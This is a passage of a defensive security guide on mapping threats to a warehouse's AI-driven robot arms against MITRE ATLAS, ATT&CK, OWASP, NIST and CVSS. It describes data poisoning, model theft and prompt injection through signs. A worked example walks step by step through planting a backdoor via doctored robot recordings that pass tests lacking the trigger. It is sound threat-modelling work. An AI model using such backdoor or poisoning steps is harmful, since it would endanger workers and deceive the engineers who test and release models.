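Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) includes added, removed and altered examples, false labels, and manipulated feedback, so it covers all the company's demonstrations and logs. MITRE rates the technique as "realized", and the file lists the Tay and VirusTotal cases as incidents. That rating describes the technique in general and may not hold for a particular system. Researchers have poisoned recordings for physical robot arms, but no real attacker is known to have done so. The company should therefore write "demonstrated" beside its own recordings.

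**Altered models.** Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) is also realized, as is its sub-technique of hiding malware in a model file. Its sub-techniques of changing the weights, the model's structure or the template that builds its prompts are only demonstrated. A map that gives only the parent's level would overstate the evidence for attacks that change the weights.

**Theft through queries.** Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) covers what a customer can extract by sending queries. ATLAS rates training an imitation on the answers as "realized", which fits the distillation campaigns against American developers. A separate sub-technique, added in March 2026, covers the resale services those campaigns used. ATLAS rates reconstructing training data from a model's outputs as only "feasible", although some organisations in IBM's breach study reported such incidents. MITRE may have found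 no documented case, or the respondents may have used the term loosely for any leak of training data. Until someone publishes the details of such an attack, it is safer to use the "feasible" rating and mention the survey in a note.

MITRE ATLAS covers the theft of model files by conventional intrusion under Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025). The entry is two sentences long and refers the reader to ATT&CK for the methods. Its maturity level is also "realized", but the technique includes theft of any "AI artifacts or other information", so that level doesn't show that a hacker has stolen a frontier developer's guarded weights. The entry has no sub-techniques for compressing weights, hiding them in a model's replies or taking a drive from a robot, so a company that needs those distinctions has to add them.

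Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) covers attacks on whatever a model's sensors record, including those that use a misleading sign or a set of mirrors. A related sub-technique covers acquiring equipment such as printed stickers, laser pointers and light bulbs. Both techniques have been demonstrated. Physical Environment Access fits less well when false laser pulses deceive an ordinary positioning program, because ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems and that program may contain no AI.

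External Harms (AML.T0048) has sub-techniques for financial, reputational, societal and user harm, and for theft of intellectual property, but none for bodily injury. User Harm is the closest, though its description mentions financial and reputational damage, and a worker hit by a robot arm may not be a user of the system.

### What ATLAS lacks for a robot

Besides omitting injury, the schema has no technique for flipping bits in a computer's memory, although laboratory attacks have ruined image classifiers that way. The company could record such an attack under Poison AI Model, which includes direct changes to weights, but that technique would not cover an attack that alters the arithmetic library without changing the weights.

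ATLAS also has no technique that describes attacks using harmful instructions that look harmless. Its LLM Jailbreak technique covers ways to make a language model ignore its safeguards, but the robots that Robey and colleagues tested also carried out harmful instructions whose wording did not trigger those safeguards.

The mitigations have the same bias towards software. One is to compare independent sensors, such as cameras and lidar, which is good advice for a robot. But none of the 37 is an emergency stop, a separate safety controller or a limit on speed or force. Human approval of an agent's actions, which MITRE recommends, would be impractical for a robot arm that chooses a new movement with every camera image. Another mitigation is to run models in the cloud so that attackers have less access to them, but this doesn't suit robots that must keep working when the network fails.

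These gaps don't make ATLAS a poor catalogue. As Cunningham and Dotter describe, its recent expansion has focused on language models and AI agents, where the contributing companies have the most to protect. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so the company should check each release for a robot label or an entry for injury.

### A published criticism and the current file

In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, objected in a draft that ATLAS leaves out lateral movement (going from one compromised system to another) and command and control (sending instructions to compromised systems). Both matter for a fleet of robots that can infect one another.

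The July file contains both tactics. Command and Control was created in April 2024 and Lateral Movement on 27 October 2025. The draft used counts from September 2025, when MITRE's catalogue listed 15 tactics. The criticism was right about Lateral Movement for that version, but was about four months out of date when the draft appeared. It was wrong about Command and Control for both versions.

ATLAS covers command and control and lateral movement thinly. For command and control, it describes a reverse shell, in which the compromised machine connects out to the attacker, and three ways of hiding instructions in an AI service or agent. For lateral movement, the main technique is using stolen login tokens or session cookies. It doesn't describe one robot taking over another via Bluetooth. MITRE leaves most of this material to ATT&CK, which is reasonable, but a map based only on ATLAS will miss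 many ordinary steps in an attack.

The dispute also shows how quickly a judgement of ATLAS goes out of date. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the total number of techniques and sub-techniques rose from 112 to 178. MITRE also reorganises existing entries. An older map may list the publication of poisoned datasets as AML.T0019, which no longer appears in the file. The attack is now AML.T0115.000. The company should record the ATLAS version beside each number so that later readers can find the entry.

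The links between catalogues need checking too. ATLAS has separate techniques for exploiting software flaws to steal credentials and to evade defences. Both link to ATT&CK's T1211, which covers evading defences, although stealing credentials is T1212. The two catalogues also change at different times. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, ATT&CK has split its Defense Evasion tactic, but the July ATLAS file still has it as a single tactic.

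### What the other schemas cover

**ATT&CK Enterprise** covers office networks, servers and cloud accounts. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, version 20 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. MITRE compiles ATT&CK mainly from real attacks, so an entry is usually better evidence of a current danger than a laboratory result, but the catalogue can miss attacks that only researchers have tried. It is much more detailed than ATLAS on phishing, stolen passwords and misconfigured cloud services. Version 20 also added techniques focused on AI, so the company may find some attacks in both catalogues.

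**ATT&CK for ICS** covers industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery and power plants. Version 20 has 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 18 types of asset. Two of its tactics have no equivalent in Enterprise. Impair Process Control covers interference with the commands and settings that run a machine, and Inhibit Response Function covers attacks on alarms and safety systems. The techniques under the Impact tactic include loss of safety and damage to property.

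ATT&CK for ICS fits the Unitree flaws well. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) reports that the April version reorganised several ICS techniques, including Modify Firmware and Insecure Credentials. An altered update belongs under Modify Firmware, and an encryption key shared by every robot belongs under Insecure Credentials. The catalogue fits less well when the fault lies in the model. A poisoned model sends its harmful command through the proper controller, with valid credentials, so ATT&CK for ICS covers the effect on the machine but not how the model came to send the command.

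**EMB3D**, another MITRE project, covers the electronics and software inside a device. The user first lists the device's properties, such as a wireless connection, a debugging port or the ability to install updates. EMB3D links each property to known threats and each threat to mitigations. Before buying a robot, the warehouse company could use the resulting list as questions for the supplier. EMB3D treats weights as data stored on the device and covers little about how a model was trained.

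**NIST's taxonomy** of attacks on machine learning, by Vassilev and colleagues, separates predictive from generative AI. It then classifies attacks by the stage of learning, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can do. This is the most useful scheme for designing a test, because a tester who is told only to try "evasion" doesn't know whether the attacker has the weights or can only see the model's outputs. The taxonomy doesn't cover how an intruder moves through a network, and it mentions physical danger mostly in examples, such as altered road signs.

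**The OWASP lists** come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes short rankings of software risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes prompt injection, supply-chain risks, data and model poisoning, and "excessive agency", or giving a model more power than its task needs. The 2025 edition dropped the 2023 edition's separate entry for model theft and covers copying a model through queries under "unbounded consumption", an entry mainly about overuse. OWASP also has lists for machine learning and AI agents. A development team can read one of these lists in an afternoon, but ten entries are too few for a full threat map.

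**STRIDE**, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is not a catalogue of known attacks. It is a list of six questions to ask about each part of a data-flow diagram. On the arrow from the warehouse company's update server to its robots, the questions produce six threats:

- *Spoofing*: another machine poses as the update server.
- *Tampering*: someone alters the weights on the way.
- *Repudiation*: an engineer releases a bad update and can deny it, because nobody kept a signed record.
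- *Information disclosure*: someone copies the weights in transit.
- *Denial of service*: someone blocks a safety fix.
- *Elevation of privilege*: a file in the update runs a program with full control of the robot.

STRIDE can find a threat that no catalogue contains, but it depends on the knowledge of the person using it. An engineer who has never heard of data poisoning may ask about tampering and think only of the finished file. STRIDE also has no category for injury.

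| Schema | Organised by | Weights | Training data | Robot hardware | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Stage of an attack on an AI system | Good on copying through queries and on alteration, brief on theft of the file | Good | Little beyond what sensors record | No entry for injury |
| ATT&CK Enterprise | Stage of an attack on a conventional network | As files that someone can steal or alter | As ordinary data | Only the robot's ordinary computers | None |
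| ATT&CK for ICS | Stage of an attack on industrial machinery | None | None | Good on controllers, firmware and commands | Loss of safety, damage to property |
| MITRE EMB3D | Properties of a device | As data stored on the device | None | Most detailed | Left to the user |
| NIST taxonomy | Type of AI, stage of learning, attacker's goal and knowledge | Copying through queries, and poisoned models | Most detailed | Little | Examples only |
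| OWASP lists | Short rankings of risks | Poisoning, and copying through queries | Brief | None | None |
| STRIDE | Six kinds of threat to each part of a diagram | If the user asks | If the user asks | If the user asks | No category |

The last column is the weakest. Even ATT&CK for ICS describes the loss of a safety function but not how badly a person could be hurt. The threat map has to take its injury figures from an ordinary machine safety assessment, which considers a robot arm's speed, its load and who can stand nearby.

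### Taxonomies for embodied AI

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published the Robot Security Framework, an early scheme made for robots, in 2018. It divides an assessment into physical, network, firmware and application layers. These are still useful headings for inspecting a machine, but the framework predates vision-language-action models and gives little help with weights or demonstrations.

A 2025 survey of humanoid robots by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici divides a robot into seven layers, from its hardware to its interaction with people, and sets 39 known attacks against 35 defences in a grid. Unlike ATLAS, such a grid would let owners see which attacks their robot's installed defences don't address. The researchers also used it to score three robots, which got between 39.9% and 79.5%. These scores are less reliable than the grid because they depend on how much weight the researchers gave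 each attack and defence, and because a documented defence may fail when tested.

In another 2025 survey, Xing, Li and colleagues sort the weaknesses of robots and autonomous vehicles by whether they come from outside, like an attack, or inside, like a failing sensor. Security catalogues usually leave out failures that no attacker caused. Including them makes sense for a robot, because an arm that misjudges a worker's position is equally dangerous whether the cause is an attacker's laser or a dirty lens. The warehouse company can use the same safety controller against both, but it needs different evidence to estimate how often each will happen.

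None of these schemes has replaced ATLAS, and the company shouldn't wait for one that does. Other firms are less likely to use them, and published surveys don't get monthly updates. Their layers and links to defences are worth adding as columns in a map that uses MITRE's attack names.

### The attacks that EU law names

A schema is voluntary, but the law can require a company to consider particular attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. It then names weaknesses specific to AI that the technical measures must address where appropriate. A map has to cover all five:

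- *Data poisoning*, for the warehouse company, could affect the demonstrations, the labels and any logs that return to training.
- *Model poisoning*, in the Act, is manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. The company's main exposure is the public base model.
- *Adversarial examples* or *model evasion* are inputs designed to make a model err. Printed patterns clearly qualify. The Act doesn't name prompt injection, but a sign that orders a robot to move fits the same description.
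- *Confidentiality attacks* have no further definition in the article. A careful map would include theft of the weights as well as recovery of training data.
- *Model flaws* are weaknesses, not attacks. A robot that fails beside a meaningless printed sheet has one.

The AI Act's list of five terms is a minimum. It omits bits flipped in memory, false laser pulses and stolen update keys, although the Act's general duty to resist outsiders covers at least some of these. The Machinery Regulation adds the duty to protect safety controls from foreseeable malicious attacks. A company that used only the five terms would therefore have an incomplete threat map of a robot.

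A separate part of the Act requires adequate security for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The accompanying recital mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft. The requirement applies to the model's developer, not to a warehouse that fine-tunes a small open model.

Article 15 may not apply to the warehouse model either. An AI system in a machine is generally high-risk if it is a safety component and the law requires an outside body to assess the machine. A model that detects people and stops the arm is more likely to qualify than one that only chooses how to grip a box. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, so the company should check the current text and dates with its robot supplier. Covering the five terms takes little extra work anyway, because they all describe things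 that could go wrong in its warehouse.

### Which schema to use for which target

The choice depends on what the attacker is after and how they would reach it:

- For weights and training data, start with ATLAS. Use NIST's taxonomy as well when planning tests, to specify what the attacker knows.
- For passwords, cloud accounts, servers and office computers, use ATT&CK Enterprise.
- For motor controllers, safety functions and commands to machinery, use ATT&CK for ICS.
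- For a robot's ports, chips, radios and update process, use EMB3D, preferably before buying the robot.
- For a language-model application, such as one that reads delivery notes, give the developers the OWASP list as a first check.
- For any arrow on the diagram that still has no threats beside it, ask the six STRIDE questions.

A company needs to combine schemas when an attack crosses from one kind of target to another. In the stolen password example, ATT&CK Enterprise describes the theft, ATLAS describes the poisoned recordings and ATT&CK for ICS describes the loss of control over the arm. These belong in one row as steps of a single attack. If the company entered them as separate threats, it would count the attack three times and might not notice that protecting the operators' accounts stops it at the start.

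Combining the steps also shows which ones several attacks share. MITRE (2026) matched incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent platform, to ATLAS techniques, drew the order of the steps and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. On the warehouse company's diagram, a bribed release engineer, a stolen signing key and a poisoned training run all reach the fleet through the update server. Requiring a second person's approval there would stop an engineer acting alone, and testing each update on two robots first might catch a faulty model before it reached the other 198.

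More schemas also mean more work to keep the map current. A firm that only runs a chatbot can leave out ATT&CK for ICS and EMB3D. The warehouse company needs both, but it can use ATLAS and ATT&CK for ICS as its main catalogues and consult the others for particular jobs. It will still have to add its own fields, starting with one for how badly a person could be hurt.

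## Filling in the threat map: a worked example

The warehouse company can now combine its inventory, its evidence and its schemas in one map. Of the ten threats below, four are to the weights, three to the training data and three to the robots.

The identifiers come from the July 2026 ATLAS file. A match is exact if an ATLAS entry describes both the attacker's action and its target, partial if it describes only one of them, and missing if no entry fits. The evidence level refers to this particular attack, so it can be lower than the level MITRE gives the whole technique.

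| No. | Target | Route | ATLAS entry and match | Evidence | Worst result | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Released weights | A thief copies them from the update server with an engineer's stolen login | AML.T0025, exact | Feasible | A rival gets the finished model | Hardware keys and a second approval |
| 2 | Weights on a robot | Someone takes the drive from a robot waiting for repair | AML.T0048.004, partial | Demonstrated | A rival gets the finished model | Encrypted drives with a different key for each robot |
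| 3 | Base model file | A hidden program runs when an engineer opens the file | AML.T0018.002, exact | Realized | An intruder controls the training machine | Safe file format, opened first on an isolated machine |
| 4 | Released weights | An intruder replaces them on the update server | AML.T0018.000, exact | Demonstrated | All 200 robots run a harmful model | Signed releases, with the signing key kept elsewhere |
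| 5 | Base model's training data | Someone poisons it before the publisher trains the model | AML.T0010.003, exact | Feasible | A trigger makes any robot move dangerously | Speed limiter and safety controller outside the model |
| 6 | Demonstrations | An attacker uploads doctored recordings from a remote operator's account | AML.T0020, exact | Demonstrated | A trigger makes any robot move dangerously | Named accounts and a second reviewer |
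| 7 | Robot logs | A compromised robot sends altered recordings, which enter the next training run | AML.T0020, exact | Feasible | A trigger makes any robot move dangerously | A limit per robot and an independent check of each pick |
| 8 | A robot's camera view | Someone leaves a printed pattern or sign in an aisle | AML.T0041, exact | Demonstrated | An arm hits a worker | Safety controller with its own sensors |
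| 9 | A robot's computer | An attacker nearby takes control over Bluetooth, then moves to the next robot | None, missing | Demonstrated | The attacker controls every robot within reach | Bluetooth switched off, a different key for each robot |
| 10 | Speed limiter and emergency stop | An intruder on the main computer disables them | None, missing | Demonstrated | An arm moves at full speed and nobody can stop it | Separate circuits that the main computer can't change |

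Seven rows match an ATLAS technique exactly, one matches partially and two have no match. The exact matches cover all three training data threats, three of the four weight threats and one of the three robot threats, the one involving what the model sees. For row 10, the closest ATLAS technique covers disabling the security settings of a software agent, not a motor controller. ATT&CK for ICS covers the two unmatched rows. Its Insecure Credentials technique covers the shared key behind row 9, and Inhibit Response Function covers row 10.

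MITRE's evidence level is higher than the company's in five of the eight rows that have an ATLAS entry, including the row for poisoned demonstrations.

The count measures how well the ATLAS vocabulary fits this company's threats, not how dangerous they are, and it would change if the company divided the threats differently. The poisoned base model in row 5 has an exact match, yet no available test can rule it out. The Bluetooth takeover in row 9 has no match, but the company may be able to prevent it quickly by switching off a radio.

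A table with every cell filled can still leave out threats. This one has no row for bits flipped in memory, false laser pulses or harmful tasks in the order queue, although researchers have studied all three. Listing a defence in the last column also doesn't show that it works.

### Fields to add

The schemas leave out several things the company needs to know. For example, MITRE assigns life-cycle phases to its ATLAS mitigations but not to its techniques. The next table adds six fields to each row.

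| No. | Kind of target | Stage | Access needed | Can the company undo the damage? | Physical consequence | Robots affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | Release | An engineer's login | No | None | 0 |
| 2 | Weights | Maintenance | A few minutes alone with a robot | No | None | 1 |
| 3 | Weights | Before fine-tuning | A file that an engineer chooses to download | Partly, by rebuilding the machine | Blow at limited speed or dropped load, if the intruder alters a model | Up to 200 |
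| 4 | Weights | Release | A release engineer's login and the signing key | Yes, from a backup | Blow at limited speed or dropped load | 200 |
| 5 | Training data | Pretraining | Web pages or other data that the publisher uses | Only by changing the base model | Blow at limited speed or dropped load | 200 |
| 6 | Training data | Fine-tuning | One operator's login | Yes, by retraining | Blow at limited speed or dropped load | 200 |
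| 7 | Training data | Next fine-tuning | Control of one robot | Yes, if records show which robot sent what | Blow at limited speed or dropped load | 200 |
| 8 | Robot | Use | A visit to the aisle | Yes, by removing the sheet | Blow at limited speed or dropped load | 1 at a time |
| 9 | Robot | Use | Bluetooth range | Yes, by reinstalling the software | Blow at limited speed or dropped load | 1, then others nearby |
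| 10 | Robot | Use | Control of the main computer | Yes, by restoring the settings | Blow at full speed | 1 |

The column on undoing damage covers only the company's systems, since nobody can undo an injury. The physical consequences in rows 3 to 9 apply only if the speed limiter still works.

The company can take values for some of these fields from the optional labels in version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws. Rapid7 (2023) lists three values for recovery after an attack: automatic, user (someone has to step in) and irrecoverable. The safety label uses the injury categories of the industrial standard IEC 61508, which range from minor injuries to several deaths.

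### One attack on all three targets

Rows 2, 7 and 9 describe parts of what could be a single attack:

1. An attacker in the car park takes control of one robot over Bluetooth.
2. The robot has already decrypted its weights to run the model, so the attacker copies them from memory. Drive encryption doesn't help at this point.
3. The attacker uses the stolen copy to work out which altered recordings would plant a backdoor, and tests them on their own computer. ATLAS has an entry for this kind of rehearsal, Verify Attack (AML.T0042), which notes that it may be hard to detect.
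4. The robot adds the altered recordings to its logs, and engineers select some of them for the next round of fine-tuning.
5. The new model passes its tests because none of them contains the trigger. A release engineer signs it, and the update server sends it to all 200 robots.
6. The attacker leaves the trigger object in an aisle.

Every hash and signature would be valid, because the harmful model would be the company's own release. Reinstalling the first robot's software after step 5 wouldn't help, since the update would put the backdoored model back on it.

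The number of altered recordings that enter the training data depends on how the engineers choose them. If each robot makes 1,000 picks a day, the fleet records 6 million in 30 days. If the engineers draw 5,000 of these at random, one robot contributes about 25 on average. Nobody knows whether 25 would be enough for the attack to work among 50,000 other demonstrations. But engineers may prefer unusual picks, because the model already handles ordinary ones well. An attacker could then make the altered recordings look unusual and get many more of them selected.

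Researchers have demonstrated the robot takeover and the poisoning of robot arms separately, but no one has publicly tested the whole sequence. The company should rate the sequence as feasible and give it its own row, linked to rows 2, 7 and 9.

The best place to stop the attack is step 4. The company can cap the number of recordings it accepts from each robot and keep only picks that another device, such as a scanner on the conveyor, has confirmed. A signature from the robot wouldn't help, because the attacker controls the computer that signs.

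### Ranking the threats

The company can sort the rows in turn by physical consequence, number of robots affected, evidence, and how easily an attacker could get access. The resulting order is 10, 3, 6, 4, 5, 7, 9, 8, 2, 1.

Row 10 comes first although it affects only one robot, because the milder consequences in the other rows depend on the speed limiter. The two weight thefts come last because they injure nobody, though they might come first for a frontier developer, whose weights are worth far more.

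This is the order before any defences. Opening only safe file formats on an isolated machine would move row 3 well down the list. Row 5 would stay near the top because the company has no easy way to remove a backdoor from its base model.

Many companies instead score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. This can put threats in the wrong order, as two rows with invented figures show.

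| Threat | Likelihood rank | Severity rank | Product | Chance per year | Cost | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Stolen drive | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 4. Altered weights on the update server | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1% | $20 million | $200,000 |

The stolen drive has the higher product, but altered weights have 40 times the expected cost. Ranks show the order of items but not how far apart they are. Altered weights would cost 400 times as much as a stolen drive, but the severity ranks of 5 and 2 make them look only 2.5 times as bad. A company without reliable probabilities or costs should sort by one field at a time, as above, instead of multiplying the ranks.

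### Severity scores and physical harm

When the company learns of a new flaw in its robots, the notice will usually include a CVSS score from 0 to 10. The published number is normally the base score, which rates the flaw itself without considering where the product is used. In version 3, if a flaw affects only the component that contains it, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

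exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user action

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

C, I and A stand for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for high damage, 0.22 for low and 0 for none. The formula has no term for injury.

The scores for the 2025 Unitree flaws show the effect of this omission. One flaw lets a nearby attacker run any command on the robot. AHA! scored it 7.3, made up of 2.07 for exploitability and 5.18 for impact. The record rates the impact on availability as "none", which is hard to defend because the published demonstration restarted a robot. Changing that value to "high" would raise the score only to 8.0, which still would not account for the risk of the robot hitting someone.

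A closely related flaw, also in the Wi-Fi set-up, scored 8.2. According to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-60017* (2025), its assessor rated the attack as harder to carry out but the damage to availability as high. The two scores therefore differ largely because of the assessors' judgement.

The other two flaws, a shared encryption key and a weak login check, scored only 4.7 and 5.0, although BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* swaps the two scores. These flaws would let one robot pass as an authorised user of the next. CVSS scores each flaw separately, so the ones that could spread a single takeover across a fleet looked the least urgent.

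Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Open Standard for Assessing the Severity of Robot Security Vulnerabilities*, raised a similar objection using the example of a plug-in car device. A flaw in the device could let an attacker crash the car, yet it scored 7.6, or 8.8 if the assessor recorded that the damage spread to other components. They also criticised CVSS for giving low weight to attacks that need physical contact, a choice that assumes computers sit in locked rooms. One of their examples, a robot that accepts commands from anyone on the network, scores 9.1. The same flaw would score 6.1 if an attacker had to touch the robot, even in a warehouse where hundreds of people could.

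The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) adds values for human harm, the age of the flaw and the different ways of reaching a robot. In a sample calculation listed by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of research software, a flaw with low damage to integrity and high human harm scores 7.3. A similar flaw would score 4.3 under CVSS 3, without the value for human harm.

CVSS 4.0 partly addresses the criticism. FIRST, the group that maintains the score, states in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification that harm to other systems can include harm to people. The optional safety label does not affect the final score, but an owner who wants injury to count can use safety values in a second set of fields, which adapt the score to the owner's site. The company would have to do this itself for the related Wi-Fi flaw, because the *CVE-2025-60017 Detail* page in NVD, the main US vulnerability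 database, has no version 4.0 assessment from NVD.

OWASP has developed AIVSS, a scoring scheme for AI agents. According to the security firm Spektion, it starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for what the agent can do, the current threat and the defences in place. In its document, OWASP warns about treating ranks as measurements, a mistake that can reverse the order of two threats.

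| Scheme | Made for | How injury counts | Main drawback for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | Software flaws | It doesn't | A robot that could hit someone may score no higher than an office computer |
| CVSS 4.0 | Software flaws, including those in industrial devices | In the score only if the assessor or owner includes it | The company may have to calculate its own score |
| RVSS | Robot flaws | As part of the score | Dates from 2018 and builds on an old version of CVSS |
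| AIVSS | AI agents | Through the CVSS 4.0 score it starts from | Still at version 0.8 in mid-2026, and needs a CVSS score to begin with |

The company shouldn't order the map by any one of these scores alone. It can use CVSS to choose which ordinary software to patch first, but for robots it should keep the physical consequence in a separate column, so that readers can see it even when the score is low.

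A severity score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System separately estimates the chance that attackers somewhere will use a flaw in the next 30 days. According to a copy of the AHA! record, the estimate for the flaw scored at 7.3 was 2.7% as of 29 October 2026, higher than for about 86% of recorded flaws. That figure helps with patching decisions, but it isn't the probability that attackers will use the flaw against a particular warehouse.

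### Where to record flaws in models and datasets

The main public list of software flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each flaw gets a numbered record that lists the affected products and versions. The AHA! record, for example, covers the Go2 up to firmware version 1.1.8 and the G1 up to 1.4.4. An owner can check whether a robot's version is affected and install a later one once the maker has fixed the flaw.

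This works poorly for a backdoored model. Thousands of companies may have fine-tuned the same base model and renamed the results, so a record that lists only the original won't lead them to the problem. A dataset may have no version number, and a copy with one bad file removed has a different hash but may still contain other poisoned files. There may also be no later version to install, because the repair is to retrain the model or choose another.

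The warehouse company should therefore record each kind of problem where other people can find and use it:

- **A flaw in software or firmware**, including a program that loads models, belongs in CVE. The company should report it to the maker first.
- **A flaw in a public model or dataset** should go to the publisher and the repository that hosts it, with the hash of the affected files. The company should put the same note in its own AI bill of materials and link it to every model descended from those files.
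- **A flaw in the company's own model** belongs in its release records, with the test that reveals it. Suppliers and customers who hold copies also need to know.
- **An attack that has happened** can go to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, from which several ATLAS entries take examples. This tells others what happened but doesn't identify which model files are unsafe.

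A specialised database can help only if someone maintains it. Alias Robotics' *Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* rates flaws with RVSS, but its public archive had 227 open issues and had gone almost two years without an update when Ecosyste.ms catalogued it. Some of its entries also have CVE numbers. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), about MiR's mobile robots, includes its RVD number in the title. Such cross-references are worth copying, because owners can still find the flaw if one database falls out of use.

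### Signs of a poor map

A reviewer who knows little about robots can still spot a map that nobody maintains:

- A threat has no named owner. "Engineering" doesn't count, because nobody in particular has to act.
- A row has no date, or its date is earlier than the last change to the model, cameras or robot software.
- A defence has no test behind it, or the only test is the supplier's word.
- An ATLAS identifier has no version beside it.
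- The evidence level is copied from a schema without checking that it fits this system.
- Several rows rely on the same defence, but no row covers an attack on that defence.
- Every risk is "medium", which gives nobody a reason to fix one before another.
- No cell says "unknown", even for the base model's training data.

In July 2026, MITRE added an entry to ATLAS on testing by friendly attackers. The entry recommends assigning each finding to an owner, tracking the repair and retesting the system. It also suggests turning each confirmed failure into a permanent test, which would let the warehouse company check every later model for the same weakness.

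"Speed limiter: installed" is a poor entry because it gives no evidence that the limiter would still work during an attack. A useful entry might read: "Speed limiter held the arm to 0.25 metres per second in 50 of 50 attempts to exceed it, with a tester in control of the main computer. Robot 117, firmware 3.2, 12 November 2026. Owner: site safety engineer. Repeat after the next firmware update."
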